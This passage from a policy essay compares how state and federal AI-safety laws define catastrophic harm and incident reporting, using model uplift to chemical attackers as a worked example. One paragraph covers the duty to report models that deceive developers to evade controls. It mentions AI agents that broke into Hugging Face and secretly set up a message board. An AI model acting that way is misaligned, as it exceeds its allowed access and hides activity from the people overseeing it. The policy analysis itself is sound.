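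The comparison reverses before an attack. The model adds two percentage points to the chemist's chance of success and 0.9 to the novice's. If a successful attack kills 60 people, the model adds an average of 1.2 deaths per attempt by the chemist and 0.54 per attempt by the novice. A court might not use this arithmetic, since it could find that help with an essential step was a material contribution even if the chemist would probably have managed without it.

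### Enforcement before and after an attack

One advantage of a harm definition is that, after an attack, investigators can count the victims and don't have to fit the attacker into a category. They still have to establish what the model contributed, which may require the attacker's conversations with it and expert evidence about what was already public. Under an actor definition that covers only novices, a company could reply that the attacker was a chemist, not a novice, and that it had followed its own framework. This could be a good defence under the state laws, which penalise companies for failing to follow their frameworks, to report or to tell the truth, and not for the deaths themselves. Victims might still have claims under other laws.

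A harm definition is harder to apply before release than an actor definition. The law sets no probability for a "foreseeable and material risk", and estimating the chance of 51 deaths requires an actor profile and an attack rate. The company must supply both, possibly in an analysis that nobody outside it will read. A company can test a model against an actor definition before release, for example by recruiting science graduates, but a model that passes may still help attackers outside the profile.

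The first version of New York's act gave the state stronger powers to act before any harm occurred. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a prohibition the amended act lacks, and the attorney general could ask a court to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Test scores alone would rarely show that a risk was imminent, so the secretary would probably need intelligence about actual attackers.

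Reports of failed attacks could supply some of that evidence, but the state laws mostly don't require them. Under the definition that all three states now use, misuse by a person becomes a reportable incident only once it causes harm. If police arrested the chemist the day before his attack, the developer would not have to report the help its model had given him. But even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might have met this definition, though lawyers could dispute whether setting up a message board without the staff's knowledge was deception.

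The first version of New York's act would have required reports of unauthorised use that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That could have included the arrested chemist, and over several years such reports would have given the state some missing information about who tries to misuse models and how far they get. The amendment removed this duty but lets the new office that administers the act consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The New York State Senate's text limits these to information that would facilitate safety and transparency, which might cover failed attacks or the attackers a company assumed in its tests.
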